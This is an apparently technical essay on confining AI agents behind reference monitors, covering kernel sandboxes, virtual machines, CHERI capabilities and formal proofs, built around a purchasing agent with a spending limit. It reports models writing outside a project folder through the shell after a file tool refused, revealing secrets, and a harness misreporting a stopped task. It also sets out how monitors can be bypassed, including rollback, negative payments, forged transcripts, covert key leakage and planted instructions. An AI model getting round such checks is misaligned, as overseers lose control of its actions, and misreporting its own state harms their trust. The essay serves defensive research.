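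*Complete mediation* means that every protected effect goes through the monitor. The simplest test is to switch the monitor off and try to make a payment. The company might discover that the payment still goes through because an employee once logged in to the bank's website from the agent's browser and the saved session still works.

The rules sometimes have to change, for example when the company adds a supplier. *Authenticated change* means that the monitor accepts a change only from someone entitled to make it, and can distinguish that person from the workload. In the test, the agent program tries to add a payee while an employee is logged in. The system fails if the monitor accepts the change because the request came from the company's account.

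Separate accounts don't always solve this. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) examines agents that legitimately edit their own stored state. If such an agent is hijacked, its malicious edits come from the same account and go to the same files as its legitimate ones, so the operating system's permissions cannot block one without blocking the other. The payee list avoids this problem because the agent never needs to edit it.

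Repeating the test with the morning's copy of the counter checks *freshness*. The system fails if the monitor accepts the old total. This attack is usually called rollback, and confidential hardware doesn't guarantee freshness for stored data. Forough and colleagues find that resisting rollback requires additional mechanisms, and the Confidential Computing Consortium warns that vendors differ on whether they cover it at all. Data moving between a virtual machine and its disk has the same problem, because the host carries that data and can deliver an old version.

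The monitor has to accept input from untrusted parties. A *safe interface* gives them no way to take over the monitor's code or to supply a value that defeats its rules. Reshetova and Bilbao distinguish malformed input, which can break code that doesn't handle it, from malicious input, which is well formed but has a harmful value, such as a false time. A tester can check for both by sending the monitor a request a million characters long, and then a request to pay minus 400 euros. If the counter is at 450, the new total would be 50, and a monitor that checks only the upper limit will store it. The agent then regains 400 euros of its daily allowance.

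*Checkable evidence* lets someone outside the machine find out which monitor is running, with which rules, and what it has approved. To test this, a tester installs a monitor with a limit of 5,000 euros and answers the company's next check with yesterday's attestation from the proper monitor. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial network that guards against reused attestations. Roughly every 72 minutes, a checker sends each confidential virtual machine an unpredictable number, and the signed report must contain that number, so an old report fails.

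If the workload takes over the running monitor, even a fresh attestation report can look unchanged, because it relies on measurements taken at start-up. Forough and colleagues add that attestation can identify the code and the model but cannot show that the model's goals are benign.

*Defined failure* means that the designer has decided in advance what happens when the monitor crashes, loses its disk or cannot read its clock, and that the outcome is safe. A tester can check this by cutting the power after the monitor has stored the new total but before it signs the payment. After the restart, the counter may be slightly too high, but a monitor that signs the payment twice fails the test. In the network that Patidar and colleagues describe, a virtual machine that fails attestation at start-up never receives the key to its disk, so the disk stays encrypted.

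A system is harder to stop safely when its host is untrusted. LWN, a Linux news site, explains that the host controls the interrupts one processor sends to another, so a confidential virtual machine cannot rely on them to halt its other processors. The host can also withhold an employee's stop command, in which case the monitor keeps paying. One remedy is a payment permission that expires unless an employee renews it every hour, so that a blocked connection also stops payments.

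### Protection profiles

Security evaluators already write requirements that don't name an implementation. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating product security, uses protection profiles, each covering a type of product such as firewalls or smart cards. A profile lists the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the security functions the product must have. An official correction to the Common Criteria defines an add-on module for these profiles as an "implementation-independent statement of security needs".

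The manufacturer then writes a second document, the security target, for its own product, and a laboratory evaluates that product. A firewall needs its own evaluation even if a rival's firewall has met the same profile. The profile is neutral only within its stated threats and assumptions. If it assumes a locked server room, a certificate is little evidence of how secure the same product would be in a public hallway.

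The seven obligations are far less formal, with no laboratory and no prescribed wording. But they can serve as a profile, with a separate argument for each deployment replacing the security target.

### Does the substrate still matter?

Some parts of a system that meets the obligations don't depend on the choice of substrate. The rule that payments may total at most 500 euros a day is the same on every machine. *Tether* writes its policy language in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, so a single definition serves as both the running monitor and the specification for proofs. That definition doesn't depend on a particular processor.

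Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, apply the same approach to hardware. They define an idealised machine with a few operations for creating, entering, leaving and attesting enclaves. The attacker controls all the other software and can interrupt the enclave between any two steps. The attacker may then change the machine's state from σ₁ to σ₂ only if

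> E(σ₁) = E(σ₂),

where E picks out the enclave's part of the state. Subramanyan and colleagues give machine-checked proofs that this idealised machine protects the enclave's integrity and confidentiality and correctly measures the enclave's initial state. They also prove that formal models of two real designs, Intel's SGX and MIT's Sanctum, refine it. A refinement is a more detailed system that does only what the abstract one allows. A programmer can therefore reason about the idealised machine and carry the result over to both designs.

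The result for SGX is weaker, though. The SGX model refines only a version of the idealised machine in which the attacker also sees some side channels, which are by-products of computing such as timing or the pattern of memory accesses. *Sanctorum* (Asanović, Song and Devadas, 2018) describes a small software layer that provides the same kind of enclave on several processors. Its threat model still depends on the isolation each processor supplies.

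Secrecy causes a deeper problem, because an implementation can leak secrets even if it does only what its specification allows. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) treats a system as the set of its possible executions and a refinement as a subset of them. A rule that applies to each execution separately still holds after refinement, since removing executions cannot create a violation. Safety properties, including the daily limit and non-bypassability, are rules of this kind.

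Whether a system keeps a secret depends on which other executions were possible. In McLean's example, a system that can produce every possible output reveals nothing about its secret input. If a developer keeps only the executions in which the secret input reappears as public output one step later, the result is a valid refinement of that system, but it reveals every secret input.

The same thing could happen to the purchasing agent's monitor. Suppose each reply carries a reference number *r*, which the specification allows to be any digit from 0 to 9. For a secret digit *k* of the signing key, all 100 pairs (*k*, *r*) are possible, so seeing *r* doesn't rule out any *k*. Now suppose a programmer takes *r* from the key, so that *r* = *k*. This still meets the specification, but only 10 of the 100 pairs remain possible, and each reply reveals up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of the key. A 256-bit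 key has at most 78 decimal digits, so if the monitor sends them in order, the agent has the whole key after 78 replies.

A leak can also follow from an ordinary design decision. Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, considers a system with two public events, A and B, and one secret event. Each can happen at most once, in any order. A developer decides that B may happen only after A or the secret event. An observer who sees B without first seeing A then knows that the secret event has happened.

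*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) adds that an implementation can often represent a single value from the specification in several ways, and a malicious developer can hide information in the choice. For example, a counter can be stored as "120" or "120.0", and which one is used can encode one bit of the key.

Researchers have solved much of this problem for formal models. Mantel's refinement operators keep the secret hidden by either removing further behaviours or restoring some that the developer wanted to remove. *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) gives conditions under which a refinement is secure. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines refinement so that it preserves step-by-step conditions that imply noninterference.

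*Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) cites a proof by van der Meyden about diagrams of permitted information flow. The proof shows that splitting a component into parts preserves a strong form of the guarantee if every flow between the new parts was already allowed between the components they belong to. The company could therefore split its monitor into a part that reads requests and a part that signs payments, but it could not add a flow from the signing part to a supplier's website unless the original diagram had one from the monitor.

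A security requirement can also be too strict. *On Refinement−Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* considers trusted components surrounded by hostile ones. An analyst who requires secrecy to survive every refinement of the whole system may compare two behaviours that could never occur in the same real system and report a leak that doesn't exist.

These results connect one formal model to another, but real processors have properties that the models leave out. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a simple program that processes a common type of cryptographic key bit by bit. It doubles for each 0, and doubles then adds for each 1, so the bits 1011 produce double, add, double, double, add, double, add. If doubling and adding draw different amounts of power, someone who measures the power can read off the key. The program can hide the difference by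 doing a dummy addition after the doubling for each 0. The program's outputs are the same on every substrate, but how easily someone can measure its power depends on the machine and on who can get near it.

Substrates also differ in whom their users have to trust. A user of *Tether* has to trust the host's kernel and the Lean compiler. A customer of the network that Patidar and colleagues describe has to trust Intel's processor, Intel's verification service and the service that releases the disk keys. NVIDIA warns that its confidential virtual machines don't protect against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

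The requirement can therefore avoid naming hardware, but the argument that a system meets it depends on the hardware used. Let R(*A*) be the claim that the seven obligations hold against attacker *A*, and let H(*s*) be all the conditions that substrate *s*, its makers and its operators must meet. For each substrate and each attacker, the designer has to show that H(*s*) implies R(*A*), and then give reasons to believe H(*s*).

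If the purchasing agent's monitor runs under a separate account on the agent's machine, H(*s*) includes the assumption that the kernel has no exploitable bugs, which is a lot to assume about such a large program. If the monitor runs on the office computer, H(*s*) includes the assumptions that the code for reading network requests is sound and that the administrator doesn't tamper with the counter.

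## Operating-system kernels and hypervisors as the boundary

The cheapest option is to run the purchasing agent's monitor under a separate account on the machine the agent already uses. The company buys no extra hardware, and the kernel keeps the two programs apart. A virtual machine costs a little more and adds a hypervisor to the boundary.

### How a kernel keeps state from a process

While the monitor runs, it keeps its working copy of the counter in memory that the agent's page table doesn't list. The stored copy is a file, which the kernel protects by checking user IDs. The kernel gives every process a user ID, which any program it starts inherits, and gives every file an owner and a set of permissions. If only the monitor's account can read and write the counter file, any shell or script that the agent starts will get an error when it tries to open the file.

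Programs running under the same user account are much less protected from each other. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Under all three, a process could read the environment variables of the same user's other processes, including secrets such as access keys. When the researchers asked a model to read such a secret, it revealed the value in 9 of 15 runs. No harness blocked the read, so in the other six runs only the model's own behaviour kept the value out of the output.

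A file's owner can loosen its ordinary permissions, but not the rules an administrator sets under mandatory access control. For example, AppArmor, a mandatory access control system for Linux, can confine the agent program to its work folder even if an employee has left the payee list open to every account.

Linux also has a system-call filter, seccomp. A launcher installs the filter before starting untrusted code, which then can't remove it. The filter can forbid whole kinds of system call, but it can't reliably protect a single file. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name. If the filter read the name at that address, another thread of the same program could change it before the kernel used it.

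Landlock avoids this race by checking access at security hooks, which are points where the kernel has already found the actual file and is about to act on it. An ordinary program can use Landlock to permanently restrict itself and everything it starts to certain folders and network ports. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for agent code, uses Landlock and seccomp for fixed rules and sends only decisions that depend on the situation to a supervisor process.

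Containers use namespaces to give a group of processes its own view of files, the network and other processes, and control groups to limit the group's use of resources. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that such a sandbox is incomplete if a tool can reach an unrestricted shell, a helper program outside the sandbox or an unfiltered channel.

### One write, from the agent to the check

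Suppose a hijacked purchasing agent tries to write a zero into the counter file.

1. The model proposes a shell command, and the harness starts a shell under the agent's account.
2. The shell makes a system call to open the file for writing. The processor switches to its privileged level and jumps to an address that the kernel chose at start-up, so the shell can't enter the kernel at a point beyond the checks.
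3. The seccomp filter runs. It lets the call through, because the agent needs to open files for its normal work.
4. The kernel follows the path and any links in it until it reaches the file itself.
5. The kernel compares the agent's user number with the file's owner and permissions, and refuses.
6. If someone had set the permissions wrongly, the security hooks would run next, and Landlock or AppArmor could still refuse.

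If every check had passed, the kernel would have given the shell a handle for later writes. The kernel doesn't repeat the ordinary permission check when a program uses a handle. So if the agent opened the counter before the company corrected the permissions, the agent can keep writing to it until the agent closes the handle or someone stops the process.

### Checks that cover a tool and miss the process

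These protections don't cover state that belongs to the agent's own account, where coding agents keep much of their state. Li and colleagues treated the agent program as an operating system and the model as its processor, then looked inside an agent for counterparts of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found 11 intact and 65 missing. Another 26 existed but relied on the model's compliance or on a check that another route bypasses, and 14 worked differently. The missing mechanisms are mostly protections, such as privilege levels, resource limits and a log that the logged program can't change. The researchers classified 84 of the 116 by their own reading of documentation and design, so the totals are largely informed judgments rather than measurements.

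Thirteen experiments tested 25 of the mechanisms on the three coding agents, in fresh containers with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of what the model does. In others, gpt-6.1-sol chose the tool calls, with five runs per condition. The results matched the prior analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for 7, and changed the verdict from missing to partly present for 2.

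Each path check covered only one tool. Even in its most permissive mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but its shell tool had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the shell to write a file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Codex CLI's stricter modes use a kernel sandbox, which blocked the write. This is expected, because a kernel rule applies to a process and everything it starts, whichever tool the model picks.

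In the most permissive mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts. When resuming a saved session, all three products accepted a forged record as a message from the user in 24 of 24 runs. They lacked a log written by a different account and an integrity check when the session resumes. Without these protections, someone who can edit the purchasing agent's transcript can hide a payment and forge an employee's approval.

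Claude Code also reported a background task as stopped in all five runs while the process kept running. A stop flag in a separate monitor would at least prevent that process from making payments.

These results apply to particular versions of three products, running one model without their interactive screens. Li and colleagues tested whether boundaries held and did not measure how often attacks succeed. They note that five out of five is a small sample, with a 95% interval that reaches down to 57%. The scripted runs don't have this problem, because the harness behaves the same way each time.

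### Moving the check into the kernel or another process

A check at the kernel's security hooks covers both the shell and the file tool. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check using eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small programs into the kernel after an automatic safety check. A person lists the files and folders that matter and marks each "allow", "deny" or "no egress". A model can suggest the marks, but a human has to confirm every one. The launcher holds the new process until a privileged service has installed the rules, and the agent doesn't start if installation fails.

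"No egress" means that a process may read the file but can't use the network afterwards. To enforce this, the kernel keeps a pair ⟨*L*, *E*⟩ for each process and for each file or channel that it tracks. *L* records which tasks have influenced it, and *E* is 1 if it may no longer send data out. When information may flow from one to another, the receiver's pair becomes

> ⟨*L*₁ ∨ *L*₂, *E*₁ ∨ *E*₂⟩,

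where ∨ sets a bit if either side has it set. The bits never switch back off. If the purchasing agent reads a confidential price and writes it to a scratch file, a second process that reads the scratch file loses the network as well. Opening a connection before reading the price doesn't help, because the hooks check again when the process sends.

The restriction also spreads through local connections between programs. If the monitor ran under the same rules, a payment request from an agent that had read the price could stop the monitor from connecting to the bank. The design has no trusted way to lift the restriction.

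Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. They derived the tests from their own threat model, so the result supports the paths they implemented but is little evidence about others. ContractWarden does not cover undeclared files, some devices and channels between programs, or protected folders more than about 32 levels above the file. File-heavy benchmarks took 12 to 13% longer in a virtual machine and 36 to 62% longer on a physical one, where the unprotected version was already much faster. In a separate measurement, the full system added about a quarter of a microsecond each time a program opened, read and closed a file, which would hardly slow an agent that waits seconds for each model reply.

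A monitor that runs in its own process needs no new kernel code. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) splits an agent into two processes. The agent process communicates with the model and has no tools, no file access and no network access except to the model's address. It sends each proposed action to an engine process, which validates the action and carries it out. The validator checks the action first with fixed rules, then with pattern rules and a small trained classifier, then with a separate language model, and finally with a human. Each time the agent process starts, it attempts several actions that the sandbox should block, and the system does not run if any of them succeeds.

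Fokou assumed a fully compromised agent and sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the validator, bypassing the model. The default settings blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fokou had added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the rules were partly fitted to the test, and unfamiliar attacks may well succeed more often. The fixed rules settled only 43 of the 280 cases. The classifier stage took about 1.9 seconds per action, which Fokou attributes to a slow software bridge.

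The process split has a weakness that the block rate doesn't measure. The engine, which has full access to the host, runs the agent's commands. The validator checks the command that starts a script but doesn't read the script, as Fokou acknowledges. A script written by the agent, which is part of the AI workload, would therefore run on the trusted side of the boundary, perhaps with enough rights to reach the validator's own files. The purchasing agent's company could avoid this by running the tools under a third account, separate from the agent's and the monitor's.

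### What a virtual machine adds

A workload that takes over the kernel of its virtual machine can rewrite every user ID, filter and hook there, but the hypervisor still confines it. The workload can reach the outside only through virtual devices, such as a disk or a network card, so a monitor on the host can watch those devices without relying on anything inside the virtual machine.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, built such a monitor for coding agents. When the agent writes to its working folder, the guest kernel makes its usual checks and then passes the operation across the boundary to a program on the host. That program stores the change in a separate layer on top of the real folder, which stays as it was. The agent sees the changed version and continues working. The monitor later merges the change into the real folder or discards it. It handles writes from tool calls,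 shell commands and scripts the same way, because they all arrive as the same file operation. Web requests go through a proxy on the host that decrypts them and can hold them back.

The monitor can therefore defer an effect as well as release or refuse it. In Hempel and colleagues' example, a set-up guide from the web tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so a monitor that has to decide at once will either block legitimate work or let an attack through. Kairos holds the write and lets the agent continue. When the script runs and tries to send a private key to a stranger, the policy blocks the request, and a second language model, the oracle, uses that evidence to discard the script.

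On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with planted instructions, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When nobody attacked it, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with the monitor and 82.7% without it. A stricter version that refused everything it would otherwise defer completed only 42.7%, and any difference in the number of attacks it stopped was within the variation between runs. When the attacker rewrote its instructions after each failure, Kairos reduced the success rate from 52.4% to 8.8%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

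The benchmarks use simulated tools with no real files or network, so Hempel and colleagues fed the tool calls to the monitor through an adapter. On the real virtual machine they measured only the delay, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request. The attack figures therefore measure how well Kairos decides what to release. The claim that nothing gets out without a release depends on the design and its assumptions, which exclude covert channels and escapes from the virtual machine. Kairos also allows all traffic to the model's provider, assuming that the provider doesn't work with the attacker.

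The three designs differ most in what has to be sound for the boundary to hold.

| Design | Trusted computing base | If the workload takes over the kernel it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| ContractWarden | The Linux kernel and its hooks, the privileged service that installs the rules, the human's choices | The rules fall with the kernel |
| Parallax | The engine process with the validator and all tools, the host's operating system | The engine falls with the kernel |
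| Kairos | The hypervisor, the host, the monitor with its file program and proxy | The monitor is still out of reach |

Confinement in Kairos does not depend on trusting its oracle. A manipulated oracle can release effects that the policy deferred, but it can't override a refusal or open another way out. The company's 500-euro limit should therefore be a rule that refuses outright, and the oracle should handle only questions such as whether an order looks sensible.

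### Is a well-configured kernel enough?

*Sandlock* starts from the view that operating systems already have, in principle, the building blocks to confine agent code. The case for this is good because the kernel receives every system call, whatever language or tool the program uses. Enforcement in the kernel therefore avoids the gaps that Li and colleagues found between one tool and the next, and Linux already includes the mechanisms.

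Checking system calls doesn't cover every effect a program can have. Once a program has mapped a file into its memory, it can change the file with ordinary memory instructions, without another system call. Linux's io_uring interface also lets programs queue operations in shared memory. Seccomp doesn't check those operations individually, although the security hooks still apply to them.

The kernel also cannot distinguish a payment of 5 euros from one of 5,000, because it handles an encrypted message to the bank as a string of bytes. Hempel and colleagues describe the same gap at the edge of a virtual machine, where a policy can refer to paths, destinations and values but not to the purpose of a tool call. The gap matters less for the purchasing agent because the bank accepts only signed orders. The monitor does the arithmetic, and the kernel only has to ensure that no account other than the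 monitor's can access the key and the counter.

The more serious objection is the kernel's size. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code. Most are for drivers that a given machine never loads, but the rest is still far larger than the supervisor that Anderson judged too large to analyse. The same kernel also enforces user identities, seccomp, Landlock, AppArmor and ContractWarden's tables, so they form one compromise domain. Stacking them protects the company against an employee's mistake in one set of rules, but it doesn't protect the counter from a workload that controls the kernel.

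Defenders can make the kernel smaller or harder to reach. A tight seccomp filter blocks system calls that the agent doesn't need, so the agent can't use those calls to reach any bugs behind them. gVisor puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the workload and the real one, though *Sandlock* notes that this slows build tools and breaks some software. Researchers have proved a small kernel, seL4, correct, but coding agents rely on the compilers, browsers and package managers of a full Linux system.

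Separate virtual machines are more practical, but they shrink the trusted base less than people often assume. Many hypervisors, including the one in Kairos, commonly run on a Linux host, so the large Linux kernel stays in the trusted base, although the workload has far fewer ways to reach it. Kairos also adds a file program and a web proxy, both of which have to process whatever a hostile guest sends them. Separate virtual machines still seem worthwhile for an agent that runs arbitrary code next to a signing key, because an attacker can no longer reach the key through a bug in the guest's kernel alone.

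Neither a kernel nor a hypervisor alone meets all seven obligations. Both can give the monitor exclusive state, and a kernel can identify the account that sent the monitor a request, which helps with authenticated change. But neither provides freshness for a counter stored on disk, or evidence that the bank could use to check from outside which monitor is running.

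## Capability systems and tagged memory

An ordinary kernel checks a program's account to decide whether the program may write the counter file. Every program running under the monitor's account can therefore write the file, including a spelling checker that the monitor starts. Programmers call this ambient authority. A program may use whatever its user may use, without having to specify which right it is relying on.

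In a capability system, a program can act only on resources for which it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. *Early Capability Architectures* recounts that Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system. Their system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. The program refers to an object by its position in the capability list, so it cannot reach the payee list with any number if the payee list has no entry.

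### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about ambient authority at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators gave it the right to write there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

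The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and Hardy doesn't blame it. The compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the user, but no way to specify which to use for a particular write. The company added a system call for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the fix didn't cover rights other than file access.

The purchasing agent's monitor could make the same mistake. Suppose it saves a receipt for each payment in a file that the agent names. A hijacked agent orders paper from the approved stationer, names the payee list as the receipt file, and puts a fraudster's account number in the order note, which the receipt repeats. The kernel allows the write because it comes from the monitor's account, which owns the file. The fraudster may now be an approved payee, even though the agent itself could never open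 the list.

With capabilities, the agent passes a reference to the receipt file instead of a name. The agent has no reference to the payee list, so it can't pass one, and the monitor doesn't need a list of forbidden file names. Linux programs can get much the same effect by passing open file handles, as long as the monitor never opens a file by a name the workload chose.

The agent is itself a deputy, since it spends the company's money while reading suppliers' text. Capabilities give less protection here, because if the agent holds a capability for requesting payments, an instruction planted in a supplier's text can get it to use that capability. Only the monitor's limits then restrict the damage.

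### Unforgeable references and the initial grant

In a capability system, the company protects the counter by never giving the workload a reference to it, so the company doesn't have to find and block every way the workload could reach the counter. This protection holds only if the workload can't make a reference itself or obtain one later.

Let *C*ₜ be the set of usable capabilities that the workload can reach after *t* steps, including those it could load from memory or derive from others. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to CHERI*, state the property that the system needs. Whatever code runs, until control passes to another protection domain,

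> *C*ₜ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ₜ.

It follows by induction that *C*ₜ ⊆ *C*₀. If nothing in the initial set *C*₀ permits a write to the counter, no program the workload runs can write to it directly. This holds for every program in the attacker class, as the definition of a non-bypassable monitor requires, and the company only has to examine the initial grant to verify this.

The set can grow when the monitor runs and returns. If the monitor passes the workload a set *D* of capabilities, in its reply or in shared memory, the workload can then reach anything that follows from *C*ₜ ∪ *D*. *D* is empty if the monitor returns only "paid" or "refused", but if it returns a reference to its whole log when the agent needed a single entry, the workload gains access to the whole log.

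### CHERI

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) builds capabilities into the processor in place of ordinary memory addresses. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International developed it, and Arm built a prototype processor, Morello, that implements it.

On a 64-bit machine, a CHERI capability has 128 bits. The address takes 64, and the rest hold the lower and upper bounds of the memory the capability covers, its permissions (such as reading, writing or executing) and an object type. CHERI compresses the bounds to make them fit. The bounds are exact for small objects, but large objects need stricter alignment and some padding. A memory allocator that skipped the padding could place a protected counter inside the rounded bounds of another component's buffer.

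An extra bit, the validity tag, shows whether the 128 bits are a genuine capability. Programs can't address the tag as memory. It travels with the data through the caches, and one common design keeps the tags in a reserved part of main memory that only the memory controller can reach. At one bit for every 128, the tags take up about 0.78% of memory. *TechReport* (2026), which describes a CHERI simulator, gives the example of 64 megabytes of tags for 8 gigabytes of memory. If a program overwrites any part of a stored capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag, and programs can no longer use those bits as a capability.

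A new capability can come only from an existing one, and its bounds and permissions can't exceed the original's. When the machine starts, the firmware receives capabilities for the whole address space. It passes narrower ones to the boot loader, which can narrow them further before passing them to the hypervisor or operating system, which can do the same for applications.

So far, this would only keep the workload out of the monitor's memory. The workload also has to be able to call the monitor, and CHERI uses sealed capabilities for that. No code can change a sealed capability or use it to access memory until it is unsealed. Suppose the company seals two capabilities with the same object type, one for the monitor's entry point and one for its private data, and gives both to the workload. A call then works as follows.

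1. The workload puts the payment request in ordinary registers and executes CHERI's call instruction on the sealed pair.
2. The processor checks that the two object types match.
3. It unseals both capabilities, jumps to the monitor's entry point and makes the private data available to the code there.
4. The monitor checks the request, updates the counter and signs or refuses.
5. It wipes its own capabilities from the registers and returns.

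The workload can't jump past the check into the signing code, because the sealed capability leads only to the entry point. The private data becomes usable only as the monitor's code takes over. That code has to wipe the registers in step 5 and any shared memory it has used.

### Reaching for the spending limit

Suppose the workload has a 64-byte request buffer starting at address 0x4000, and the monitor keeps the daily limit in the next 8 bytes, starting at 0x4040 (0x40 is 64 in base 16). Both lie on the same 4-kilobyte page, so a page table can't give the workload access to one without the other. On CHERI, the workload holds a capability for the buffer alone, but it tries to change the limit from 500 to 50,000.

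| What the workload tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Moves the address in its capability to 0x4040 and writes 8 bytes | The write would end at 0x4048, beyond the upper bound, so the processor raises an error |
| Writes 8 bytes at 0x403C, half of them inside the buffer | The write would end at 0x4044, so the whole write fails |
| Asks for a copy of the capability with an upper bound of 0x4048 | The processor raises an error or returns a copy with no valid tag |
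| Writes the exact 128 bits of a capability for the limit into the buffer and tries to use them | An ordinary write can't set the tag, so the bits are only data |
| Uses the monitor's sealed data capability directly | The processor raises an error because the capability is sealed |

Moving a capability's address out of bounds isn't an error in itself, because CHERI has to run existing C code, much of which computes such addresses without using them. In Watson and colleagues' formal definition, a load checks the tag first, then the seal, the permission and the two bounds, and then consults the page table.

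On CHERI, the monitor and the workload can share one process as long as the workload's capabilities don't cover the monitor's memory. *Enabling Security on the Edge* (2025), which builds a network stack from compartments isolated this way, describes a hybrid mode where the programmer marks only some pointers as capabilities. A default capability confines accesses through the other pointers, so much of an agent's existing software might run in a compartment without a rewrite.

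Memory capabilities don't protect files if the kernel still grants file access by account, because all compartments in one process share an account. The workload can't touch the counter in memory, but it could use a system call to open the file where the monitor stores it. To prevent this, the company would have to block the workload's system calls or route them through the monitor. Hardy warned in 1988 that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

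### Memory tagging is a different tool

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), like CHERI, keeps hidden bits beside memory but uses them differently. MTE gives each 16-byte block a 4-bit tag and puts a matching tag in otherwise unused bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two on each access, so it detects the error if a program reads or writes past the end of a buffer into a block with a different tag.

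There are only 16 tags, so a random guess matches about one time in 16. After *n* independent guesses, the chance of at least one match is

> 1 − (15/16)ⁿ,

which passes one half at 11 guesses. That is still useful against a stranger who exploits a bug in an honest program, because the first wrong guess will usually crash it. A hostile workload is in a better position. It writes its own code, and the pointer's tag consists of ordinary bits that its code can set. If it can catch the errors, it needs at most 16 attempts to find the tag on the counter. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of CHERI in defence, notes that CHERI relies on neither secrets nor probability.

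Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, released with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, strengthens the same approach. It combines immediate tag checks with memory allocators that keep different types of data apart, and it defends the tags against leaks through side channels. It is meant to make bugs in Apple's software hard to exploit, and it doesn't create compartments for hostile code in the same process. For the purchasing agent, either product fits most naturally inside the monitor, because the monitor's code for reading requests may have a bug.

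Programmable tags go further than both. In the micro-policies design of Azevedo de Amorim and co-authors (2015), every word of memory carries a large tag whose meaning software defines. For each instruction, the hardware checks the tags involved against a table of rules, then either tags the result or stops the program. The company could tag the counter "monitor only" and add a rule that only instructions tagged "monitor" may write to it. It would also need a rule restricting jumps into the monitor's code, because the workload could otherwise jump to the point just after the check and use the monitor's instructions to write to the counter.

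This comes close to Anderson's reference monitor in hardware, checking every instruction against rules the company can change. The designers proved several of their policies correct on a simplified machine. But the hardware has to carry and look up the tags, and the rules become part of the trusted computing base.

### Proofs and their assumptions

The best-known proofs about a capability system are for seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of C. It provides little beyond memory separation, scheduling and messages between programs, and it needs no special processor because it keeps each program's capabilities in kernel memory. Its developers proved in 2009 that the C code does only what its specification allows. In 2011 they proved that, given a suitable initial distribution of capabilities, a program can change only what that distribution permits, a property called integrity.

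The confidentiality proof followed in 2013. The seL4 team first rewrote the specification to leave no choices open to the implementation, which avoided McLean's problem of refinements that leak secrets. The theorem does not cover timing channels, so a program could still signal by how long it takes to do something.

These results assume that the hardware works as documented, that the start-up code is correct and that devices can't write to arbitrary memory. The results don't cover every processor or configuration, and the classic ones concern a single processor core. A company would also have to show that its own distribution of capabilities meets the theorem's conditions.

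Coding agents need Linux, which seL4 can run in a virtual machine while the monitor runs outside it as a separate small program. The workload could then take over the whole Linux kernel without gaining a capability for the counter. Of the kernel-based designs for an agent that runs arbitrary code, this one seems to have the strongest argument, if the proofs cover the configuration the company uses.

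Bauereiss et al. (2022) proved that Morello's CHERI instruction set has the property *C*ₜ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ₜ for arbitrary code until control passes to another domain. They used a tool to translate Arm's full specification into the language of a proof checker. Using the full specification makes the result unusually realistic, but the proof does not cover the chip itself, where a design or manufacturing error could still break the property.

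The monitor's own code needs a separate proof, because a proof about the processor doesn't cover it. Cerise, a method that Georges and co-authors published in 2024, can prove properties of known code that runs alongside unknown code. Roughly, its central theorem is that unknown code can't break a stated invariant if every capability it receives is safe to share. A capability for the workload's own buffer is safe if everything reachable through it is safe, and one for the monitor's entry point is safe if the monitor preserves the invariant however anyone calls it. The prover therefore examines the monitor line by line but doesn't have to examine the workload.

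Such a proof protects only against what the invariant rules out. The invariant "the counter never exceeds 500" would still let the purchasing agent make a negative payment, which restores part of its allowance. The company would do better to prove that the counter equals the money actually paid out today *and* never exceeds 500. Cerise also works with an idealised machine, much simpler than Morello. The two proofs support each other informally, but they don't form a single proof from the monitor's code down to a real chip.

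### Products, speed and agents

Arm released Morello in 2022 as a demonstrator for companies to test, according to the University of Cambridge. Commercial chips are only now appearing. In September 2026, Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reported that SCI, a British company, had made its first ICENI devices and had orders worth over £2 million. ICENI devices are microcontrollers, small processors for embedded devices, and can't run a coding agent on Linux, though a payment monitor might be simple enough to fit on one.

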